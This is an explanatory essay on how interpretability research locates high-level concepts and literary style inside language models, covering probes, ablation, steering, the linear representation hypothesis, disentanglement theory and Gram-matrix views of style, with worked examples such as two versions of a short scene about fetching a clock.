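# Locating High-Level Concepts and Literary Style Inside Neural Networks

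## Representations, locations and style: the background

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It uses a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training on a very large body of writing adjusts the weights until the network predicts well what comes next. Although nobody writes rules about irony or Jane Austen into the network, a trained model can often distinguish one author's prose from another's and imitate either passably, so its internal state must differ with the style of the text. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the insides of trained networks, including whether a researcher could point to some part of that state and show that a style, or any other high-level concept, is located there. A concept is high-level, roughly, if no single word form is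 enough to identify it, as with sentiment, honesty or a narrator's voice.

Researchers disagree about where neural networks represent high-level concepts and literary style, partly because they don't all agree on what counts as a location, what it means for something to be represented there, or what style is.

### The parts of a language model

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Alibaba's small open models Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, for instance, use 896 and 2,048 numbers per token. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers.

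Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. For every token, it computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then adds a weighted mixture of information from their vectors to the token's own vector. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own pattern of weights. In "The secretaries near the car", attention can carry the plural from "secretaries" to the position where the model predicts "has" or "have". The feed-forward part works on each token separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to them, and compresses the result to the original length. When researchers refer to a language model's neurons, they usually mean the entries of that longer list.

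Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Both add to it. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the vector for a token after layer *i* is

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i),

where a(i) is the output of the attention part and m(i) that of the feed-forward part. This running sum is the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to every later layer, unless some layer in between cancels it. After the last layer the network turns the vector at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

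An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token. Researchers look for concepts mostly in the activations, which change with every input, rather than in the weights, which stay fixed after training. A 500-token page produces 15,000 residual-stream vectors in a 30-layer model, not counting the activations of individual neurons.

We can picture an activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. A direction is a fixed vector *v* in that space, usually of length one, and the dot product h·v (the sum of the products of matching entries) measures how far an activation *h* extends along it. If h·v is high for positive film reviews and low for negative ones, the direction tracks sentiment. Properties of the input or the coming output that the network represents are called features. The linear representation hypothesis is that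 many features are represented as directions.

### Where a concept could sit

A single neuron usually doesn't correspond to a single concept, though it is the obvious first place to look because researchers can number it, observe it and switch it off. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows a neuron in an image classifier that responds to a mix of dog noses and metal poles. Dreyer and colleagues found a neuron in another image model that fired for clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks, as *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports. This response to several unrelated things is called polysemanticity. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly.

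The same thing happens in language models, though it is harder to measure than the pictures suggest. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared the 30% of neurons in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, that were most active on positive film reviews with the 30% most active on negative ones, and found that the two sets overlapped by more than 60%. But a neuron that responds to film reviews of any kind would be in both sets, so the overlap does not necessarily mean that each neuron mixes unrelated things. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) used a test set built around words with several senses, and found that about 57% of the input pairs that activated supposedly mixed neurons shared a word form. Such a neuron may just respond to a word like "bank", in any of its senses.

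Most neurons also don't have counterparts in other networks. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports a comparison of GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting point, in which 1–5% of neurons activated on the same inputs across models. A finding about a specific neuron therefore applies mostly to the training run that produced it.

Neurons can still help locate a behaviour. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. They set all feed-forward neurons outside a chosen group to their average values and found that a group of about 200 was enough to preserve the behaviour almost completely. These neurons may still be hard to interpret individually, and number agreement is much simpler than a prose style. But a small group of neurons is a possible location for a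 concept or style, and *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for such groups at scale.

A concept might also be located in something larger, such as a layer or a token position. Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, could read positive and negative sentiment best from the middle layers of three Llama models, while finer emotions such as fear and surprise were often easiest to read from layers near the beginning. The token positions can be unexpected ones, such as commas. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, gave a model short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, then swapped in activations from stories with the preferences reversed. Swapping only the activations at the commas changed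 the model's prediction of a character's mood by 37%, about as much as swapping those at the phrases before the commas (38%). Since a comma has no sentiment of its own, the model had evidently stored a summary of the clause there.

A concept can also be represented as a direction. Tigges and colleagues derived a sentiment direction in GPT-2 by five different methods, and the results agreed closely, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 (1 means that two directions are identical). The directions were spread over many coordinates of the residual stream, so inspecting coordinates one at a time would not have revealed them. A concept may also need several directions, which together span a subspace. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, built eight emotion directions in the two Qwen models, spanning at most seven dimensions. On tweets, that subspace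 captured 57–59% of the sentiment direction (as a share of its squared length), compared with about 1% or less for random subspaces of the same size.

Finally, a concept may be a pattern over many positions that no single activation holds. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, report something close to this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. Its emotion directions track whichever emotion matters at the current token. They do not by themselves keep a lasting record of how a character feels, but the model can recover one by attending to earlier positions. Describing where a concept is located therefore usually means giving several things, such as a direction, a layer and the token positions where it appears, for example the commas.

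### Four claims about a located concept

A researcher who has such an address might make four claims about the concept, from weakest to strongest. The concept is *readable* there if one can decode it from the activations. It is *used* if the network relies on it to produce its output. It is *controllable* if changing the activations there changes the output as intended. It is *explained* once we know how the network computes it and uses the result. It is easy to move from one claim to the next without justification, and the example of positive or negative sentiment shows how much the claims can differ.

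To show that sentiment can be read from a model's activations, Di Palma and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that take the activations as input and predict a label. On sentences from film reviews, a probe on Llama 3.2 1B was right 94.5% of the time. When the researchers asked the same model for the sentiment, it was right 72.1% of the time, so the activations held information that the model's answers did not reflect. Part of the probe's advantage came from its training on 6,920 labelled sentences, and in the largest of the three models the gap shrank to under three points. A probe's accuracy also shows only what a classifier can extract from the activations, which the network itself may not use.

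Testing whether the network uses the information requires an ablation, an experiment that removes it. Tigges and colleagues selected reviews that Pythia-2.8b, an open research model, classified correctly, then deleted the sentiment direction from every token at every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Deleting random directions had almost no effect. Pythia-2.8b therefore appears to use the sentiment direction to classify these reviews.

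It does not carry over smoothly to other models. When Khan and colleagues removed the whole emotion subspace at one layer of each Qwen model, accuracy on tweets dropped by more than nine points, but this took out far more of the activation than removing a random subspace did. When they scaled the removal down to match, removing the emotion subspace lowered accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 points more than removing random ones, and on film reviews the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Going by the sizes they report, however, the scaled removal left more than half of the emotion component in place, so these small differences are not clear evidence that the models barely use the subspace. The models probably make some use of it for tweets, but apparently nobody has measured how much.

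The measured loss also depends on what is scored. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026) reports much larger losses, up to 37 points, from deleting a positive–negative direction in three models. But it measures the accuracy of an outside classifier trained on the unaltered activations, and deleting a direction that the classifier depends on is bound to hurt it. This is further evidence that sentiment is readable along the direction, but it gives little indication of whether the models' own answers rely on it.

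The usual method of control is steering, which adds a direction to the activations while the model writes. Tigges and colleagues started from an enthusiastic film review and added the negative direction in growing amounts. The continuations became steadily more negative but stayed coherent. Results elsewhere are less consistent. Radwan could steer Llama and Mistral models but not Qwen or Gemma ones, whereas *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports effects in all nine models it tried, including Qwen and Gemma. However, Radwan measured the polarity of the output, while the figures for the nine models are changes in emotion activations. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy left the text fluent, while steering towards anger produced garbled profanity. Three raters who did not know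 which text was which agreed that the tone had shifted in the intended direction, but few people would call producing garbled text control over how a text is written.

Steering a network along a direction can change its output even if its activations rarely move that way without intervention, so control over the output does not imply that the network uses that direction. Khan and colleagues make this point about their own steering results.

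Explanation is the rarest of the four. For reviews built on one fixed template ("I thought this movie was …"), Tigges and colleagues traced how GPT-2, a small model, processes sentiment to nine attention heads. Some of these heads read the charged adjective and verb and write a summary onto a later token, "movie". Others read from all three places and pass the result to the final position, where the model chooses its next word. Swapping only the sentiment direction at the adjective and verb flipped 58% of the model's answers. Swapping everything the circuit took from those two positions flipped 97%, so a good part of the relevant information lay outside that direction. The explanation is partial, because the study largely left out the feed-forward layers and how the model comes to treat "never fail" as positive.

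### What style is

Style here means the recurrent choices in how something is said, as distinct from what is said. Sentiment is not style under this definition, because changing a review from praise to blame changes what it says. Much of the computing literature has nonetheless treated sentiment as a style. *Text Style Transfer* (2020), a review of programs that rewrite a text in another style, counts sentiment among the field's most popular benchmarks but calls its status as style arguable. Researchers in that field tend to define styles by whatever labels the texts in a corpus carry. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) concludes that there is no consensus on what the word "style" means.

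Stylometry is the statistical study of style. Its classic case is *The Federalist Papers*, 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under a shared pseudonym in 1787 and 1788. Hamilton and Madison each claimed the same twelve essays. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace compared how often the two men used small words. Hamilton, for example, wrote "upon" about three times in every thousand words, while Madison hardly ever used it. Mosteller and Wallace combined the rates of many such words into odds for each disputed essay. The odds favoured Madison for all twelve, which settled the question for most historians. Small words help identify a writer because they depend little on the subject and writers seldom pay attention to them.

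John Burrows, a literary scholar, turned the idea into a general measure in 2002. Take the *n* most frequent words in a collection of texts. For each word, express its frequency in a given text as a number *z*, the distance from the collection's average in standard deviations. Burrows's Delta between texts A and B is then the average gap:

Delta(A, B) = (1/n) × Σ |z(A) − z(B)|,

with the sum running over the *n* words. A low Delta suggests a common author. The method often works, and this has an awkward consequence for anyone studying networks. A model could recognise an author from the rate of "upon" and a few dozen other words, and hold nothing that a critic would call a grasp of the style.

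Some researchers define literary style by surface features. *Low-Level Linguistic Controls for Style Transfer and Content Preservation* (2019), for example, proposes counts of pronouns, prepositions and punctuation marks as an excellent definition. Literary scholars generally want a broader one. *Exercises in Literary Style*, a Princeton University project on language models, suggests that style might mean narrative tropes, the agency of characters and the representation of time. The disagreement is largely about scale, since word choice and punctuation are visible within a few tokens, while perspective, pacing and the order of telling belong to the whole passage. *Text Style Transfer* (2024), an introductory overview, counts paragraph organisation and the progression of themes as part of style. It also notes that some work in the field assumes instead that certain tokens carry style and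 the others carry content.

An author's style is also distinct from a genre's style and from a technique. An author's style is a set of habits that recurs across that author's books. A genre's style belongs to a form, such as the sonnet or the police report, and many writers share it. A technique is a single device that any writer can use, even for just a paragraph. In free indirect style, for example, the narrator gives a character's thoughts in the third person without writing "she thought". An experiment on Austen's novels might locate her own style, the style of the English novel of her period, or free indirect style, and it takes some care to tell which.

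### One scene in two styles

A man goes to an empty house to fetch a clock.

> Owen unlocked the door at six. The hall was cold. He took the clock off the shelf and wrapped it in his coat. It had stopped at ten past four. He set the key on the sill, went out and pulled the door shut.

> When at last he took the clock down from the shelf and wrapped it in his coat, it stood at ten past four, as it apparently had for months, for nobody. Could a hall really grow so cold in one spring? He would leave the key on the sill. One did leave keys on sills. It struck Owen only after he had shut the door behind him that he had let himself in at six, the hour when his father used to wind the clock.

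Some of the differences between the two versions are local. The first has no sentence longer than fourteen words, and its only punctuation is full stops and a comma. The second has a semicolon, a question mark and words like "apparently" and "really". Counting these features would be enough to distinguish the two versions, and a probe would very likely distinguish them too.

Other differences can't be located in particular words. On its own, "One did leave keys on sills" could come from a book on household habits. Only the surrounding sentences make it Owen's thought, an excuse he offers himself. The order of telling also differs, since the first version tells events in the order they happened and the second leaves the hour of his arrival until the end.

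The two versions also differ in content. The father appears only in the second, since a style that looks back needs a past to describe. *Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets* (2021) separates two ways in which a change of style can affect content. It may add or remove details, as when a specialist's text loses precision in a version for lay readers, or it may keep the details and alter the meaning. The second version of the clock scene clearly adds details and arguably alters the meaning too, because an errand has become an act of mourning. A direction that distinguished these two passages might therefore track long sentences, mentions of fathers, or grief, and the sentiment direction alone might be enough to separate them.

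These models cannot attend to later tokens, so the network can detect that the second version delayed the hour of arrival only once the last sentence gives it. If a single activation represents that choice, it must be at one of the last few tokens. Otherwise the choice exists only as a relation between positions about eighty words apart.

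## What theory says about where a concept can be found

A model may register the delayed hour in the clock scene without representing it as a direction. The idea that features are directions is a hypothesis, and researchers have meant different things by it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong version, in which every feature that a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak one is almost impossible to refute, because failing to find a direction for one feature in one model doesn't rule out directions for other features or in other models. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that such a claim is testable only if it names the model, the layer, the feature and the data.

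Whether a probe finds a concept can depend on which feature it is trained to detect. Lee and colleagues cite a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black discs from white ones in its activations were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99%. A language model may likewise not use a critic's categories, such as irony.

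### The linear representation hypothesis

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the most exact statement of where a concept can be found, starting from the last step of a language model. The model turns a context *x* into a vector λ(x), has a vector γ(y) for every word *y* in its vocabulary, and gives *y* a probability proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). Park and colleagues define a concept as something that can change while everything else stays the same, such as male to female. Pairs of words that differ only in this respect, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", define the concept. It has a linear representation among the word vectors if the differences γ("queen") − γ("king"), γ("woman") − γ("man") and so on all point the same way, whatever their lengths. Let *g* be the direction they share.

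This definition has a direct link to probes. Suppose that the next word must be either "king" or "queen". The logarithm of the odds for "queen" is

λ(x)·γ("queen") − λ(x)·γ("king") = α λ(x)·g,

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. So the same direction *g* reads the concept from the context for every pair of words, which is what a linear probe tries to do.

Steering needs a second direction, in the space of context vectors. Park and colleagues define it using pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". If all such pairs differ along one direction, then adding that direction to a context raises the odds of female words relative to their male counterparts. It doesn't change the odds for any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as French versus English.

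The direction for reading a concept and the direction for steering it are different objects, and training does not determine the angle between them. Applying any invertible linear map *A* to all the word vectors and its inverse transpose to all the context vectors leaves every probability the same but can change the angles between concepts. Park and colleagues therefore choose a rule for measuring angles that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, and prove that the two directions coincide under this rule. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) draw a stricter conclusion in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. They argue that because a steering vector and a probe change differently when the coordinates change, a good probe and successful steering support two distinct hypotheses, even when both are called "linear representation".

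However, whether the hypothesis holds does not depend only on the choice of coordinates. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, describes an "all-or-none" theorem: under certain conditions, if one model has a linear property of this kind, so does every model with the same output probabilities.

The theory of Park and colleagues is of limited use for style. Lee and colleagues point out that it applies only to the last layer, whereas sentiment was easiest to read from middle layers. The theory also assumes that the next word determines the value of the concept, as "queen" determines gender, but no single word determines whether a passage is in Austen's manner.

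### How many directions fit

If features are directions, a model needs many of them. A space of *d* dimensions can hold at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions, and any further features must interfere with those already there. But a high-dimensional space can hold far more than *d* directions that are *almost* perpendicular, as the LessWrong post *thoughts on toy models of superposition* explains, and superposition relies on this.

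The cosine of the angle between two random vectors in *d* dimensions is typically about 1/√d in magnitude. If both vectors have length one and the space is rotated so that the first lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's *d* coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. For d = 4,096, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, the typical magnitude is 1/64, or about 0.016.

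The probability that two random directions in d dimensions have an absolute cosine larger than ε is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2), so about exp(dε²/4) directions can coexist with no pair exceeding ε. In 4,096 dimensions, a limit of 0.1 allows roughly 28,000 directions, nearly seven times the number of dimensions, and a limit of 0.15 allows about ten billion.

Superposition works only if few features are active at the same time. If *k* other features are active, each with strength 1, reading one feature by a dot product picks up noise of about √(k/d) from them, where *d* is the number of dimensions. The noise is 0.16 when 100 others are active, which is small compared with a signal of 1, but it would be 2.6 if all 28,000 were active, and the signal would be lost. An individual author's style suits superposition in this respect because it is absent from nearly all texts.

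Finding that two directions are nearly perpendicular is weak evidence for anything, since random directions are nearly perpendicular too. Park and colleagues found that directions for independent concepts were perpendicular under their way of measuring angles, but Lee and colleagues note that later work weakened this finding for that reason. The sequel to Park and colleagues' paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extends the theory to concepts with no natural opposite, such as "animal", and represents categories as polytopes, which are solids with flat faces. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same right angles and polytopes appear practically everywhere, including where they should not.

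### Concepts that need more than one direction

The days of the week are the best-known counterexample to the strong version of the hypothesis. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might split this way, but the two coordinates of a point on a circle do not, because each constrains the other. For example, when one is at its maximum, the other must be zero.

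Engels and colleagues searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for irreducible features. They trained no labels into the search, but grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn a large set of directions without labels. They found circles on which the days and the months lay in calendar order. To test whether models use these circles, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 29. They then changed the activation's position on the circle to that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this pushed the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as replacing the entire activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of 49 correctly, about as many as guessing would, so a model can evidently have such a circle without being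 able to calculate with it.

The weekdays form a circle, which lies in a plane, and a plane is a linear subspace, as Engels and colleagues and Yao and colleagues accept. The circle shows that not every feature is a single direction, but features could still occupy small linear subspaces.

There is also reason to doubt that the weekdays form a continuous circle. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, as they would on a continuous circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Steering along the ring hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train, while steering perpendicular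 to the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours. In tens of thousands of web page excerpts, the activations clustered at the seven days and left the space between them empty. The model seems to represent the days as seven separate points that happen to sit in a ring, and to represent the time of day elsewhere.

Concepts with real intermediate values may be different. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that moving the activations along a fitted curve smoothly changes the model's outputs about colours and temperatures. The fitted shape can also be a surface. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) found that a sphere fitted a model's representation of places on Earth better than the alternatives tested. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) decoded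 a map of the night sky from most of the large open models they examined, with median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees.

Curvature makes little difference to a probe if the curve is nearly straight. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model represents the nesting depth of brackets along a curve, but that in the later layers one direction accounts for more than 90% of the variance. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that the direction needed to read a model's estimate of an average changes with the average, so a probe needs at least two dimensions. If ornateness were represented this way, a direction derived from plain and slightly ornate prose might be the wrong one for late Henry James.

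A concept may have no direction or curve at all. Lee and colleagues cite a study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B that found linear representations for relations whose terms often appear together, such as country and capital, but not for those whose terms appear together less often, such as company and chief executive. By analogy, a model might have a direction for a much-quoted author but not for an obscure one, though factual relations are very different from prose styles.

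The number of places a concept occupies can also depend on how we describe the model's mechanism. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studies how a model decides where to break a line of text, finds that discrete features and a continuous curve sometimes describe the same mechanism. The discrete description is easier to discover automatically, but it splits the mechanism into many small pieces.

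### Why unlabelled data cannot pick out the factors

Even if style has its own direction or small subspace, someone still has to find it. Unsupervised disentanglement is the attempt to do this with an algorithm that works out, from unlabelled data, which underlying factors vary from text to text. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without further assumptions.

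Two factors are enough to see why. Say that each text has a formality z₁ and a pace z₂, which are independent and follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2). This depends only on the distance from the origin, so a plot of many texts is a round cloud, which looks the same however one turns it. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees and define

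u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The variables *u* and *v* are also independent, follow the same distributions as z₁ and z₂, and determine z₁ and z₂ exactly. A process that generates texts from *u* and *v* can therefore produce the same texts, equally often, as one that uses formality and pace. But *u* mixes formality and pace, so raising it makes a text both more formal and faster. An algorithm given only the texts cannot determine which pair of axes is the true one.

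Locatello and colleagues proved that any two or more independent factors with a probability density, normal or not, can be remapped in infinitely many ways so that every new factor depends on every old one while the distribution stays the same. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods designed for disentanglement. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and without labels they could not tell which models had succeeded.

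A network may still have a direction for formality, and a researcher can look for it with labelled texts, but a method without labels depends on its assumptions. For example, independent component analysis, a classical technique, can recover the factors if they are independent, are far from normally distributed and combine by simple addition, because their joint distribution then no longer looks the same from every direction. Sparse features, which are zero most of the time, are far from normally distributed, and sparse autoencoders rely on that sparsity.

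### Pairs that share their content

Another way out is to use pairs of examples. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021), von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues assume that a function *f* turns content *c* and style *s* into an observation x = f(c, s). Each observation has a partner x′ = f(c, s′) with the same content and an altered style. An encoder *g*, a network that converts an observation into a short list of numbers, then learns to minimise

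E‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² − H(g(x)),

where E stands for the average over pairs and H is the entropy, which measures how widely the encoder's outputs spread over a fixed range. The first term removes style, since any output that depended on style would differ within some of the pairs. On its own, though, a constant output would satisfy it perfectly. The second term rules this out by rewarding the encoder for keeping as much variety as it can, and the only variety that doesn't break the match is variety in content. The result contains all the information about content and none that comes from style alone.

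The proof needs several assumptions:

- The function *f* is smooth and invertible, so each observation has exactly one content and one style.
- Content and style vary continuously, and practically every combination of the two is possible.
- The content is exactly the same in both members of a pair.
- Every aspect of style has some chance of changing, over a range of values.
- The encoder has as many outputs as there are dimensions of content, unlimited data and perfect training.

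Content and style need not be independent, which is a real advance on the usual theory. But when style depends on content, the encoder's output can also be used to predict style, just as anyone who knows that a text is a police report can guess a good deal about how it is written. In simulations, the output always accounted for at least 98% of the variance in content. It accounted for 7% of the variance in style when all the factors were independent, and for 80% when style depended on content.

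"Style" in this theorem means whatever varies within a pair. In the image experiments, the researchers made pairs by altering pictures. When they changed the colours, hue became style and the encoder discarded it. The same happened to position when they cropped the pictures.

Literary style only partly fits the theorem. If an editor changes only the contractions on a page, the two versions share everything else, and the theorem roughly applies. But the two versions of the clock scene also differ in content. Owen's father appears only in the second, so he would count as style under the theorem. Invertibility is also doubtful for prose, because a sentence like "One did leave keys on sills" can be read as the narrator's remark or as Owen's excuse. Words also do not vary continuously.

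The pairs can also be reversed, so that each contains two passages by one author on different subjects. The passages then share the author's habits, and the theorem's "content" is the author's style. But two chapters of *Emma* also share a village, a set of characters and a period, and an encoder would keep all of these. Using passages from different Austen novels would remove the shared village but not the period or the genre, and Austen wrote no fiction in a very different genre, such as science fiction, to pair with them.

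### Style as a statistic over positions

So far we have treated style as something a single activation could represent. Leon Gatys and colleagues represented it differently for images, in a method that repaints a photograph in the style of a given painting.

The method uses a network trained to recognise objects. Each layer has a number of channels, and each channel computes a response at every position in the image, for example to diagonal edges. *Controlling Perceptual Factors in Neural Style Transfer* (2016) gives the calculation. Put a layer's responses into a table *F* with one row for each of the *M* positions and one column for each channel. The Gram matrix is

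G = FᵀF / M.

A Gram matrix's entry for two channels is the product of their responses, averaged over all positions. *Exploring the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2016) interprets this as how often two features appear together. The program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to bring the responses at one fairly deep layer close to the photograph's and the Gram matrices at five layers close to the painting's.

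Take an image with three positions and two channels, whose responses are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). Leaving out the division by *M*, the first channel with itself gives 1² + 0² + 2² = 5. The second gives 0² + 1² + 1² = 2, and the two together give 1×0 + 0×1 + 2×1 = 2. The matrix is

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Channel 2 | 2 | 2 |

Swapping the first and third positions changes the responses to (2, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), but the entries are still 5, 2 and 2 because the sums contain the same terms in another order. The same is true of any reordering of the positions, as long as both channels are reordered in the same way.

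Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*, proved that matching Gram matrices is equivalent to matching the distribution of responses across positions, as measured by one particular statistic. Style in this sense is a property of all the responses together and can't be located in any single one. *Improving the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2016) reports that the original method generally does very well with repetitive styles, as one would expect from a measure that ignores composition.

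Stylometry had treated prose in much the same way. If each channel stands for a word, and its response is 1 where the word occurs and 0 elsewhere, the diagonal of the Gram matrix lists the frequency of every word. All the other entries are zero, because no position holds two words. Burrows's Delta uses only these frequencies from a text. With a language model's activations instead of word counts, the other entries could carry information too, such as how often irony coincides with formal diction.

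An author's style may therefore be a statistic over many positions in the text rather than a direction in the activations at one position. For example, how often a writer uses semicolons can be typical of them even though no single semicolon is. A model could still use attention to compute this statistic and store it at one position, as happens with a clause's sentiment at a comma. In that case, a search for a direction would succeed late in a passage but fail near its beginning.

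The Gram matrix does not capture order in prose. Reversing the sentences of the plain clock scene makes Owen pull the door shut before he has unlocked it, but leaves the matrix of word counts unchanged. A transformer's activations would preserve more information about order, because each one depends on the words before it. Running the model on the reversed sentences would change the activations, and very likely their Gram matrix.

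The statistic can also capture some order if we multiply one channel's response at each position by another's at the next, then add the products. In the toy case, channel 1 followed by channel 2 gives 1×1 + 0×1 = 1 before the swap and 2×1 + 0×0 = 2 after it. A measure like this might detect a habit of following long sentences with short ones. It would help little with the delayed hour in the second clock scene, because that delay spans the whole passage. The delay also happens only once, so it would hardly change any average over a novel of 100,000 words.

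## Probes: reading high-level concepts from activations

The simplest way to find out whether a concept varies along a direction is to train a probe to predict the concept from a layer's activations, keeping the network's weights fixed. If the probe predicts well on new texts, the concept is readable at that layer, which is the weakest of the four claims about a located concept. Most disputes about probes are about what a good score is evidence for beyond this.

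### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose we want to know whether a model's activations distinguish formal from informal prose.

1. Run the model on a few thousand passages and save one activation *h* per passage from a chosen layer, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens.
2. Label each passage *y* = 1 if it is formal and *y* = 0 if it is informal.
3. Fit a weight vector *w*, with one number for each dimension of *h*, and a constant *b*.
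4. Test the result on passages that played no part in the fitting.
5. Repeat for every layer and see where accuracy peaks.

The probe's estimate of the probability that a passage is formal is

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means choosing *w* and *b* to minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

which is small when *p* is close to 1 for formal passages and close to 0 for informal ones. With two dimensions, weights of (1.5, 0.5) and b = −0.5, the activation (2, −1) gives 1.5×2 + 0.5×(−1) − 0.5 = 2, so *p* is about 0.88 and the probe answers "formal". The weight vector is itself a direction in activation space. A cruder method skips the fitting and uses the difference between the average formal activation and the average informal one.

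Testing on new passages is essential because, in 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can perfectly separate 4,000 points under almost any labelling, even a random one. Accuracy on the training passages therefore doesn't show that the probe has found the concept. The new passages should also come from different books or websites, since the probe may otherwise be detecting the source instead of the concept. Averaging activations over tokens is especially important for style, because the average can reflect how often a writer does something, such as ask questions, while a single token's activation can't.

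### Control tasks and selectivity

A high score on held-out texts doesn't prove that the model represents the concept, because the probe may have learned the task itself. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a sufficiently expressive probe recovers any property computable from the input. For example, a large classifier trained on a model's first layer, which holds little beyond the words, might learn to recognise irony on its own.

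Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They assign each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same in every sentence, so "run" might always be category 7. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

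If 90 of the 100 words in a test set occurred in training, and the control task has two equally likely labels, a probe that memorises perfectly will get those 90 right and should guess half of the other ten correctly, scoring 95% on the control task. If it scores 97% on the real task, its selectivity is 2 points, and memorisation could account for nearly all of its success. A probe that scores 96% on the real task and 60% on the control task has a selectivity of 36 points, which is much better evidence about the activations.

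Hewitt and Liang found a contrast of this kind when they probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden units, first layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The larger probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and over twenty on the control. The comparison between layers matters more for locating a concept. Probes on the first layer predict parts of speech slightly more accurately, but probes on the second are more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that first-layer probes may be more accurate because word identity is easier to read from that layer.

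High selectivity, however, can mean either that grammar is easy to read at a layer or that individual words are hard to read there. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on control tasks dropped substantially when the activations came from a network with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe.

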